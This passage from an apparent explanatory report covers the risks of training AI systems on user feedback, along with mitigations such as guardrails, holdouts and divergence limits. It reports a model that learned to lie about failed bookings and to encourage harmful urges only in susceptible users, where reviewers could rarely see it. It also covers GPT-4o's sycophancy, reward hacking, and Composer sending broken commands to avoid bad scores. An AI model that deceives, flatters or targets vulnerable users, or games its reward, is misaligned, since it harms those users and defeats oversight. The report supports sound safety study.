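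The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users. The conversations with the top sixteenth of ratings became good examples, and those with the bottom sixteenth became bad ones. The researchers trained the model on both, then started the next round with the updated version. There were four kinds of conversation:

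| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To lie about the booking or discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the dangers |
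| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. In the booking case, users couldn't see the failed tool call, so a false confirmation pleased them as much as a real one. Cursor's argument about real users doesn't cover this kind of fault.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour with high ratings, which isn't realistic for someone seeking help with an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first situation with a mixture of users. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a minority were easily led and rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges. The model could read a short description of each user's history and character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage those urges in them while giving the others appropriate advice. The result held when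 the descriptions didn't say those users were gullible.

A model can learn to do this without any ill will. Encouraging everyone would lower the ratings from 98% of users, and encouraging nobody would give up the extra approval from the other 2%, so the model gets the highest total reward by identifying the 2% and encouraging only them. This targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. If all the harmful answers go to 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none.

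The researchers tried two ways to reduce the harmful encouragement. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training, but this had little effect, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. They tested four versions of this filter, including one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, and the filter often let this through. Some harmful behaviour also survived because the model could learn it from the borderline conversations that passed the filter.

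Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users) often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference. Adding safety examples improved the test scores, but the targeted encouragement continued. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a reader looking for stated bad intentions would rarely have found any.

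The researchers invented the users and chose situations in which harmful answers would earn approval. They acknowledge that one of these situations, in which users try something harmful and enjoy it, is unrealistic. The study therefore can't show how often such behaviour would arise in a real product. It does show that ordinary training can lead a model to give harmful answers to a susceptible minority, if one exists and the model can recognise its members. Sharma and colleagues' ratings data from Claude suggest that some real users reward answers that distort their beliefs or judgement.

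Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also point out that users' ratings are in one way riskier than those of paid annotators, because a model can learn what works on a particular user. It usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. In a real conversation, it may have information about the user's job, worries and opinions, especially if it can draw on earlier chats.

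### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after that paper, a much milder version of the problem reached the public. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained its April update. The company combines several rewards in training, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and it also changed memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting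 sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to the sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

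Several checks failed to stop the release. The model generally did well on OpenAI's tests with fixed sets of questions, including those for behaviour, but none of the tests in the release process was specifically for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, not on ordinary people who might take bad advice. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

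A more basic weakness of the A/B test was that it used thumbs ratings as a measure, when OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. OpenAI also judged such tests by users' choices between two answers and by how much people used the product, but a good result on thumbs was not independent evidence that people were better off. If an error in the thumbs signal had helped shape the model, the same error would also improve its test result.

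Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

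By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. On Tuesday, according to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

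Changing the instructions was quick but may have been a superficial fix. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (Goldman, 2025) that a company trying to stop a model from being sycophantic might instead teach it to avoid only obvious sycophancy. The filtered booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment did something similar when it stopped lying and began to discourage bookings.

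### What a case about thumbs shows about behaviour

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, so the GPT-4o update is not an example of training on implicit signals. Explicit feedback avoids some of the errors that affect implicit signals. A visit can last longer because the user's doorbell rang, for example, but a user who gives a thumbs-up has at least judged the answer.

The problem of pleasing the user carries over more directly to behavioural signals, because flattery can improve them too. Training makes a model produce whatever earned the reward, whether or not the user meant to give feedback. OpenAI's A/B tests also included usage patterns, and the company evidently saw no reason in them to stop. Adding behaviour to the reward would therefore not have been a reliable safeguard.

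A reward based on session length may cause more problems than one based on thumbs ratings. It would be less closely tied to anyone's judgement, and it could favour both flattery and needless delay.

### Training on users' choices between two answers

User feedback had shaped GPT-4o well before the April update, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The full text, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes how, millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred. OpenAI used these choices, which are also explicit feedback, in a training method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

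People who worked on the model told the reporters that early versions with a lot of this training were not noticeably better on internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors also choose between two answers. Over-optimisation would look like this in its early stages, but these results don't prove it, because users may have valued clearer or warmer writing that a science test doesn't measure. The number of daily ChatGPT users also rose, by what one person called a "'wow' bump".

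The success encouraged engineers to keep using these signals in later updates, even though some staff warned that relying too heavily on the signals could make the model unsafe. One person described the method as training a model to copy users' preferences and then maximising its score. Gao and colleagues had studied the same procedure three years earlier.

The article also links the approach to severe harm. Some people became delusional or manic during long periods of use, and families have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement before safety. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how far the chatbot caused these crises and whether the same people would have become ill anyway. The reporting relies heavily on unnamed sources and can't settle that question, but it does show that the company had heard internal warnings before the April update.

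When OpenAI released the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One user wrote that the bonds people had formed with the older model were a measure of its success. A company that relies on revealed preference would have to count those bonds as success too. Some doctors see the same attachment as a risk for vulnerable people, and OpenAI cannot tell from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or daily use which users it is helping.

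In December 2025, as Google's models gained ground, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. According to the Journal, Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing, but it gave no figures for the balance.

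## Feedback loops between the model, its users and its logs

A company that trains a model on users' reactions usually does so repeatedly, as Cursor does with Composer. The logs for each round therefore depend on what the previous model produced, and an error that was harmless in the first round can grow in later ones.

Four different things can change between rounds, and each leaves a different sign in the data.

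| What changes | How it happens | A sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs reach the log | The model produces more of whatever earned reactions before | One style collects more and more successes, but its success rate per showing stays the same |
| How users act | People adapt to the product | The same answer draws different behaviour than it used to, while survey answers about it stay the same |
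| Which users remain | Dissatisfied people leave | Average satisfaction rises, but people who were there throughout are no happier |
| What users want | Repeated exposure alters people's tastes | People with the usual feed come to want different things from people randomly assigned to another feed |

### How a small head start grows

Suppose a chatbot can write brief or detailed answers, and users like 60% of each. The first version happens to write detailed answers 55% of the time. After each round, the company retrains the model to use each style in proportion to the square of the number of liked answers logged for it. This rule is invented, but it represents any training method that gives the more successful style more than its proportional share.

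In 1,000 answers, the detailed style earns 330 successes and the brief style 270. The next version's share of detailed answers is

330² ÷ (330² + 270²) = 60%

If the company keeps repeating this, the share rises from 55% to 60%, then 69%, 83% and 96%. After four rounds the chatbot has almost stopped writing brief answers, although users like them just as much. If the first version had written brief answers 55% of the time, their share would have risen to 96% instead.

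Dividing successes by the number of times each style appeared removes the drift:

detailed: 330 ÷ 550 = 0.6

brief: 270 ÷ 450 = 0.6

The two scores are equal, so the next version and later ones write each style half the time. This is a simple case of inverse propensity weighting.

Without the correction, a slightly worse style can also win. If users liked 65% of brief answers and 60% of detailed ones, the detailed style would still have more successes in the first round, 330 against about 293. Its share would rise to 56%, 58%, 62% and 69% over successive retrainings. With the correction, the brief style would get 54% from the first retraining onwards. But the correction becomes unreliable once one style is rare, as it does for search results that few people see.

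The drift also depends on how strongly training favours the winner. If the company had used the successes rather than their squares, the share would have stayed at 55%.

Lerman describes a similar effect among real people in the MusicLab experiment, in which participants listened to songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. Songs that were popular early became more visible and attracted more downloads. A few songs dominated, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical copies of the site. Song quality, which the researchers measured in a control condition, predicted popularity poorly.

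*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop for recommenders that learn from users' choices. It gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes and compared four common kinds of recommender with an ideal one given their true tastes. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user chose one item based on its position in the list and a slightly imperfect estimate of how much they would like it.

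The researchers measured the overlap between two users' choices by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people each choose 10 items and 4 are the same, the overlap is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. When the researchers trained a recommender only once, the overlap between similar users rose slightly above the ideal recommender's level and then fell back. When they retrained it at every step, the overlap kept growing without a matching gain in how much people liked what they chose. Users who benefited less from the recommendations generally overlapped more with their closest match.

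Some of the difference may come from the items available to each group and not from the feedback loop. The recommenders that trained once had 50 steps of random recommendations to learn from and could then recommend only items from that period. The others had 10 such steps and could go on to recommend newer items.

*T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a tool for simulating recommenders, repeated the experiment with 400 runs of each recommender and got qualitatively similar results. The researchers worked only from the published description, which was ambiguous in places, and ruled out many interpretations before reaching the one that best matched the original results. The match is therefore weaker evidence than if they had fixed every detail in advance.

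When the simulated creators of the items could respond to users' choices, each began with varied work and gradually produced a narrower range. This happened even when the recommender chose items at random, so a recommender isn't the only possible source of narrowing.

### When users adapt to the system

People learn how a product responds to them and adjust their behaviour. Someone who notices that pausing on a video brings up ten more like it may start scrolling past videos they enjoy. Someone who finds that a chatbot tries harder after a complaint may complain about answers that were good enough. The log would then show less interest or more dissatisfaction, although neither person's opinion had changed. AI summaries on search pages have a similar effect, because someone who closes the tab may have found the answer in the summary rather than given up.

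Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general way to study models that change the data they learn from. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. People can also react to the model deliberately. In the paper's simulation, loan applicants changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, but became no more likely to repay.

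A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, illustrates this with watch time. A video app shows a video more prominently when it predicts a long watch time, and this makes people watch it for longer. In a simple version,

watch time = contribution of the video itself + feedback × predicted watch time

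Suppose the video itself contributes 4 minutes of viewing and each minute the model predicts adds another half minute (both numbers are invented). If the first model predicts 0, people watch for 4 minutes. The next model predicts 4, so people watch for 6. Later models predict 6, 7 and 7.5, and the predictions approach 8. A prediction of 8 produces 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 minutes of viewing, so the prediction is correct and retraining doesn't change it.

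With feedback of 1.2, the predictions would go 4, 8.8, 14.6, 21.5 and keep rising without limit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the data change little enough when the model changes, compared with how sharply the training error penalises a wrong choice. In the watch-time example with squared errors, the feedback has to be below 1. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even when the feedback is stronger. With feedback of 1.2, a suitable penalty would bring the prediction to 5 minutes. People would actually watch for 10 minutes, but the app could still rank videos correctly if the feedback were the same for all of them.

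Sometimes no stable model exists. If a traffic app predicts a clear road, drivers may fill it, and if the app then predicts a jam, they may stay away. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example where the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so retraining alternates between two models forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that when predictions have strong effects, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute.

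### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Hardt describes retraining as finding a "stable signal", the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. This is reassuring if the feedback is equally strong for every item. If it varies, the ranking can settle on the wrong order. In this invented example, the second video is better but gains less from a prominent place:

| | Contribution of the video | Feedback | Stable prediction |
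|---|---|---|---|
| First video | 4 minutes | 0.5 | 8 minutes |
| Second video | 5 minutes | 0.2 | 6.25 minutes |

The app ranks the first video higher, and that choice looks correct in the log because people do watch the video for 8 minutes. More data from the same system would not reveal the mistake.

Hardt shows how a team could estimate the feedback from three successive models. For the first video, the prediction rose by 4 minutes and then by 2, so the feedback is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. From this, the team could calculate that the video itself contributes 4 minutes. The method fails if the audience or the feedback changes in the meantime. Even the video's own contribution may not measure quality, since a misleading thumbnail can also keep people watching regardless of what the model predicts.

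A stable model may not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a video. Suppose people finish a video 60% of the time when the app predicts 50%, and each 10-point increase in the prediction raises the true rate by 3 points. Repeated retraining settles on a prediction of 64.3%, which matches the true rate. Its average squared error is still 0.230, because each person either finishes the video or doesn't. Predicting 75% would reduce the error to 0.225, even though only 67.5% of people would then finish, because individual outcomes vary less as the true rate moves further above 50%.

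A model that predicts 75% has a smaller error, 0.225. The true rate is then 67.5%, so the prediction is too high. But it also makes people finish the video more consistently, which reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds. A company that minimised error on the data its own model produces would choose this model because it makes users easier to predict, even though its prediction is wrong.

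The stable model is close to the one with the smallest error when the feedback is weak, but can be far from it when the feedback is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining reliably settles on the model with the largest error. The error in all these cases does not measure whether people were glad they watched.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Suppose an app has 60 users with a satisfaction of 0.9 and 40 with a satisfaction of 0.4. These numbers are invented. The average is

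(60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.4) ÷ 100 = 0.70

If half of the second group leaves, it becomes

(60 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4) ÷ 80 = 0.775

The dashboard shows a clear improvement, although nobody is better off and 20 people were unhappy enough to leave. The second group also falls from 40% of users to 25%, so it supplies a smaller share of the next round's training data. If the new model serves that group worse as a result, more of its members will leave.

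*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can happen even when the groups start out equal. In one example, the model must choose a single number, but one group wants −1 and the other wants 1. A person's loss is the squared distance between the model's number and the one they want, and people with a higher loss are more likely to leave. The same number of newcomers joins each group in every round.

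If the groups are the same size, the model outputs 0 and both lose members at the same rate. But if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the number that minimises average loss moves towards what that group wants. That group then keeps more of its members and the other loses more. With the departure rates in the paper, a small gap between the groups grows by about 10% per round. Eventually the model gives one group exactly what it wants, even though a company that tested only the first version would have found that it treated both groups equally.

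The same pattern appeared in a simulated classification task. Accuracy was high and similar for two groups of equal size at the start, but after 500 rounds there was almost no data from one of them.

Their solution gives extra weight to the examples with the largest losses, without needing to know who belongs to which group. They tested it on an autocomplete system with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker retyped ten tweets, written in either African-American English or Standard American English, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers collected 1,000 responses to systems trained on different mixtures of the two dialects and used them to simulate which users would stay.

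For African-American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, while both fell slightly for Standard American English. The ratings came from real people, but the departures were simulated because running the whole loop with real users would have cost too much. The workers were also retyping other people's tweets, so their answers may differ from those of people writing in their own dialect. The method is also weaker in products open to abuse, because an attacker's bad examples can look like those of a poorly served minority.

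A team that wants to keep users from a minority group also has to know why they leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that rules that seem fair in each round can worsen the imbalance between groups if they equalise something other than what makes users leave. For example, giving two groups equally accurate search results won't keep the second group if its members are leaving because the pages load slowly.

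### When the product changes what people want

In Chaney's simulation, people's tastes never changed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that each click or missed click can change a person's interest in an item.

In their simulation, a recommender shows one user five items at a time. The chance of a click depends on the user's interest, with an interest of 0 giving a 50% chance and an interest of 1 giving 73%. For some items, a click raises interest by up to 0.01 and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. At an interest of 0, the increases and decreases cancel out on average. At 1, clicks are more common than misses, so interest rises by an average of

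0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.0046

each time the item appears. A small initial preference therefore tends to grow, and a small dislike tends to deepen.

All the recommenders designed to please the user quickly narrowed their choices to the five items whose appeal grew most with clicks. The one given those items in advance narrowed fastest and earned the most clicks in the long run. Algorithms that had to learn the user's interests were slower. Even random recommendations eventually pushed interests to extremes, though much more slowly. Adding some random choices to a good recommender could speed up the process by helping it find the five items.

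Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so that the recommender can limit how often any one item appears. In their model, this prevents interest from growing indefinitely.

The results depend on the assumption that clicking an item makes someone want it more, and that this desire can grow without limit. But someone who has watched forty videos about sourdough may be tired of the subject. The model also has only one user and treats the items as unrelated. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that collaborative filtering, which recommends items by comparing people's choices, works because users and items are related.

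### Whether a model can gain by changing its users

In Jiang's simulation, tastes changed as a side effect of recommendations, but such changes could also improve a recommender's score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. The second method includes driving away people whose behaviour is hard to predict.

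A model trained only to predict the next click normally cannot learn the second method, because the benefit comes later. The researchers call this a hidden incentive. They found that it could take effect once they added a second layer of training that compared several models over a longer period.

One experiment tested population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each model had to guess two random numbers. The best guess for each was 0, but guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in future. Ordinary training almost never produced this higher guess. Population-based training with large populations often did, because models that had been less accurate earlier because they made the higher guess had easier numbers to predict by the time of the comparison.

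The next experiment simulated a news site. Showing an article to one type of user always increased that type's interest in the article's topic, and users visited more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more quickly. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate models without it, while below 60% they caused less.

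Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they built the drift into the simulated site, and ordinary models caused some drift too. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase the drift even if the developers never change the stated goal. Moving the models between groups of users fixed the problem in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

Real companies also have outer loops. An engineering team that runs A/B tests for several weeks and keeps the winners is selecting models by what happens over those weeks. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this process at YouTube, in which agents based on Google's Gemini models propose changes to the ranking model, including its reward. The agents choose which versions to test on live traffic and use the results to decide what to try next. People review the final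 results. The system runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 when engineers worked by hand.

One reward the agents devised includes a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with the site. It raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. The paper reports nothing about changes in users' tastes or in which users stayed, so this result isn't evidence that the process manipulates anyone. But nothing in the selection process, as described, would rule out a reward that improved the metric by changing people's tastes.

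*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied recommenders that plan ahead. Its simulated users moved towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with particular tastes also made less random choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The study compared a recommender that looked only at the next choice with one trained to maximise engagement over time. It scored the chosen items by users' tastes at the time, by their starting tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

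| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for unusual shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead scored best on the usual measure, but it shifted users' tastes so far that, judged by their original tastes, they got nothing from what they were choosing. The short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, though less. Adding a penalty greatly reduced the shift but also reduced engagement somewhat.

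Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulating users would be rewarded, and say that real settings may not reward it. Their simulated users also had simpler tastes than real people do. The penalty has a more basic problem, because not every change in taste is bad. A person who learns to enjoy opera through a recommender has moved away from their starting tastes, and may be glad of it. The researchers compare people with users of a random feed partly to allow for natural change, but a random feed is an odd standard for how someone's tastes should develop. They describe the penalty as a cautious default that may also flag harmless changes.

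The penalty also requires a company to predict how tastes will change before it releases a new recommender. The researchers trained a model to make these predictions from logged choices. The model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score on the three measures, predicting 8.91 when the true total was 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalised one. With real users, a company would have no true total against which to check the prediction.

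### Evidence from real platforms

The simulations show that feedback loops can do harm if people respond in certain ways. It is much less certain that people do respond in those ways, and many of the field studies that Jiang and colleagues review date from before 2019, when feeds were different.

Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 that the films recommended on the website MovieLens became less varied over time, as did the films people engaged with. That fits the simulations, but tastes might also narrow without a recommender, because someone new to a film site may try many genres before settling on a few.

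In 2015, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic separated the effects of Facebook's algorithm from those of users' choices, and found that the choices played a larger role in creating echo chambers, where people mostly see opinions like their own. But if earlier recommendations had influenced what people chose to click, they would have counted some of that influence as the users' own choice. Jiang and colleagues see the result as support for their view that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that depends on how people's interests respond.

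Findings on political content are mixed. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) found that online services were associated with more polarisation between users, but also with more exposure to opinions from the side they liked less. Barberá and colleagues (2015) found signs of echo chambers on Twitter for political issues, while three later studies of online news found evidence against them. The strength of a feedback loop may therefore vary by platform or topic.

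Lerman cites more recent work finding that social media users adapt what they post towards content that gets high engagement, and that people at risk of eating disorders see more recommendations about extreme dieting on short-video apps. The second finding is worrying whatever its cause, but the recommender may have detected and fed an existing interest rather than created it. Lerman also notes that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health, although reviews consistently find that the two are associated.

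Watch time feeding back into the rankings would explain Kuaishou's gradual shift towards long videos. But creators may also have been uploading longer videos, and the company may have changed its policies.

The complaints about GPT-5's coldness are just as hard to interpret, because any of three explanations would produce them. The people who missed GPT-4o may have wanted a warm chatbot all along. GPT-4o may have led them to want one, or it may have attracted and kept people who liked warmth while others left.

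## Detecting and limiting the distortion in a running system

A team can't guarantee that a proxy will keep tracking satisfaction, but it can prepare to detect early when it stops doing so, and limit the harm in the meantime. This depends on evidence kept out of the training process, which the team has to start collecting before training and continue collecting for months after release.

### Before training

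Suppose a company wants to reward its chatbot whenever a user copies part of an answer. The team should first write down what copying indicates, where that holds, and what would show that it no longer does. They might write that copying indicates success at the task for code and drafts but not for personal advice, and that they will drop the signal if copying rises by 5% while the share of surveyed users who got what they needed stays flat. The 5% is invented, but the team needs to set a figure in advance, because once a launch is waiting, people find reasons why a flat survey doesn't matter.

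The team should also list ways the signal could rise without helping anyone, and watch for them later. For example, a chatbot could get users to copy more often by putting ordinary sentences in boxes with a copy button, or by splitting one script into four pieces. The work takes a few days, plus an initial survey to check that people who copy are more satisfied. Meta's attempt to predict the results of its own experiments suggests doing the survey first, because no later step can fix a bad label.

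The list covers only the failures somebody thought of. Few teams would have guessed, for example, that Cursor's Composer would send broken commands to avoid a bad score.

### During training

A guardrail metric is one that the team monitors but does not optimise. If it worsens, the team blocks the release. For the copying reward, guardrails could include answer length, the share of requests the model attempts, and accuracy on questions with known answers. The team measures them on each saved version of the model during training. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, the team should stop and read the highest-scoring answers, where any exploit is likely to be most obvious.

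Guardrails usually take few resources to measure, and false alarms are the bigger problem. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless release would trip at least one 64% of the time. Requiring stronger evidence before blocking a release reduces false alarms but lets more real harm through. In March 2026 OpenAI said that its pilot of ads in ChatGPT had shown no impact on consumer trust metrics. That result is more reassuring if the pilot could have detected a small effect.

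Guardrails can also miss slow decline. If a team compares each release only with the one before and can't detect an accuracy drop of less than half a percentage point, accuracy could fall almost five points over ten releases without triggering an alarm. Comparing every release with one fixed earlier version avoids this.

A different problem is that the logs contain mostly the kinds of answer the current model tends to give. Randomising some outputs helps with this. If the chatbot from the previous section, which drifted into writing detailed answers 96% of the time, gives a million answers a day, the company could choose the brief or the detailed style at random for 1% of them. That would yield about 5,000 randomised answers in each style every day, enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points in how often people like them. The company would also know each style's propensity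 exactly, instead of having to estimate it from biased logs.

If one style pleases ten percentage points fewer people, about 500 users a day who would have liked the other style will be dissatisfied. The company should randomise only among answers that have passed its safety checks, and probably not at all for medical questions. Randomising also can't show how people would react to an answer the model never writes, or how months of brief answers would affect them.

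### Limiting how far training may move the model

A signal that tracks satisfaction in the old model's logs may stop doing so when a new model behaves differently. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this in *Correlated Proxies*. They start with a trusted model and a proxy that correlates with the true reward on that model's normal behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a model with a lower true reward than the trusted one.

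In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times, because the two are correlated in ordinary driving. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the original data did not show that the proxy could fail this way.

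Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a team can rule out such a loss if the trained model stays close enough to the trusted one. With gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

where r is the correlation and χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures the distance between the models. To calculate χ², one finds how many times more likely each output has become, averages this over the new model's outputs, and subtracts 1.

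Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1. If χ² is 2.25, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.5) ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the model may have improved, but the proof no longer rules out harm.

The guarantee is nearly useless for signals that correlate weakly with satisfaction. With a correlation of 0.1, the proxy gain must be at least 99.5% of its upper limit, √χ², before the formula guarantees any improvement. The swipes and viewing times that Williams and colleagues recorded on phones had correlations of about this size.

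Developers usually limit KL divergence instead, which can fail when a proxy has rare, huge errors. In the earlier example, the share of outputs with an error of 1,000 rose from one in a million to 1%, and the KL divergence was only 0.09. The χ² divergence is about

0.01 × (0.01 ÷ 0.000001) = 100

With errors of a million, the KL divergence fell to 0.0002, but χ² would still be 100. A limit on χ² would therefore block a trick that a KL limit allows.

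Comparing only a model's actions with those of a trusted model can also miss large differences in outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a model that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted much like the trusted model, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit how far a model departs from the trusted one in the situations it reaches as well as in its actions. The table gives the true reward. Higher is better, and the columns use different scales.

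| | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained on the proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² limit on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Both limits prevented the disastrous results in the second row. The χ² limit did clearly better than the KL limit on glucose, but its advantage for the chatbot was smaller than the variation between repeated KL runs. The chatbot wrote only single replies, so limiting its actions was equivalent to limiting the situations it reached. In a long conversation the two would differ, because slight changes in each reply can together lead to a very different situation.

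These results use the best strength for each limit, which a team could find only if it knew the true reward. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers didn't train on it because they found that, with enough optimisation, a model could hack it too.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a model to do well under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. The team chooses how low a correlation to assume, and a lower value makes the model more cautious. In several simulated environments, the resulting models had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw's method. The correlation covers only behaviour the trusted model showed, so neither guarantee extends to new behaviour. Preventing new behaviour also rules out untried improvements, and a model kept close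 to a predecessor that flatters users will keep flattering them.

### At release

A/B tests usually last days or weeks. A holdout is a randomly chosen group that keeps the old version for much longer. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes Facebook as running thousands of A/B tests a day while keeping a group of users who receive none of the changes, so that the company can measure the combined effect of the changes over time.

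This combined effect can differ greatly from the sum of the individual results. Suppose a team releases 20 changes, each of which seemed to raise satisfaction by 0.3 percentage points. Those results add up to 6 points, but the holdout might show a gain of only 2. Some changes looked good by luck, which is partly why the team picked them, and the effects of others overlap or fade. Some changes can also be harmful only when combined, as OpenAI suspects happened in the GPT-4o update.

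A holdout has to be fairly large. If 1% of 10 million users keep the old model and 5% of them answer a survey, the company gets 5,000 answers. That is enough to detect a difference of about 1.6 percentage points between their answers and everyone else's, but not one much smaller. The company also has to keep the old model running, and users in the holdout miss real improvements. Security and safety fixes should go to everyone, even though this makes the comparison less clean.

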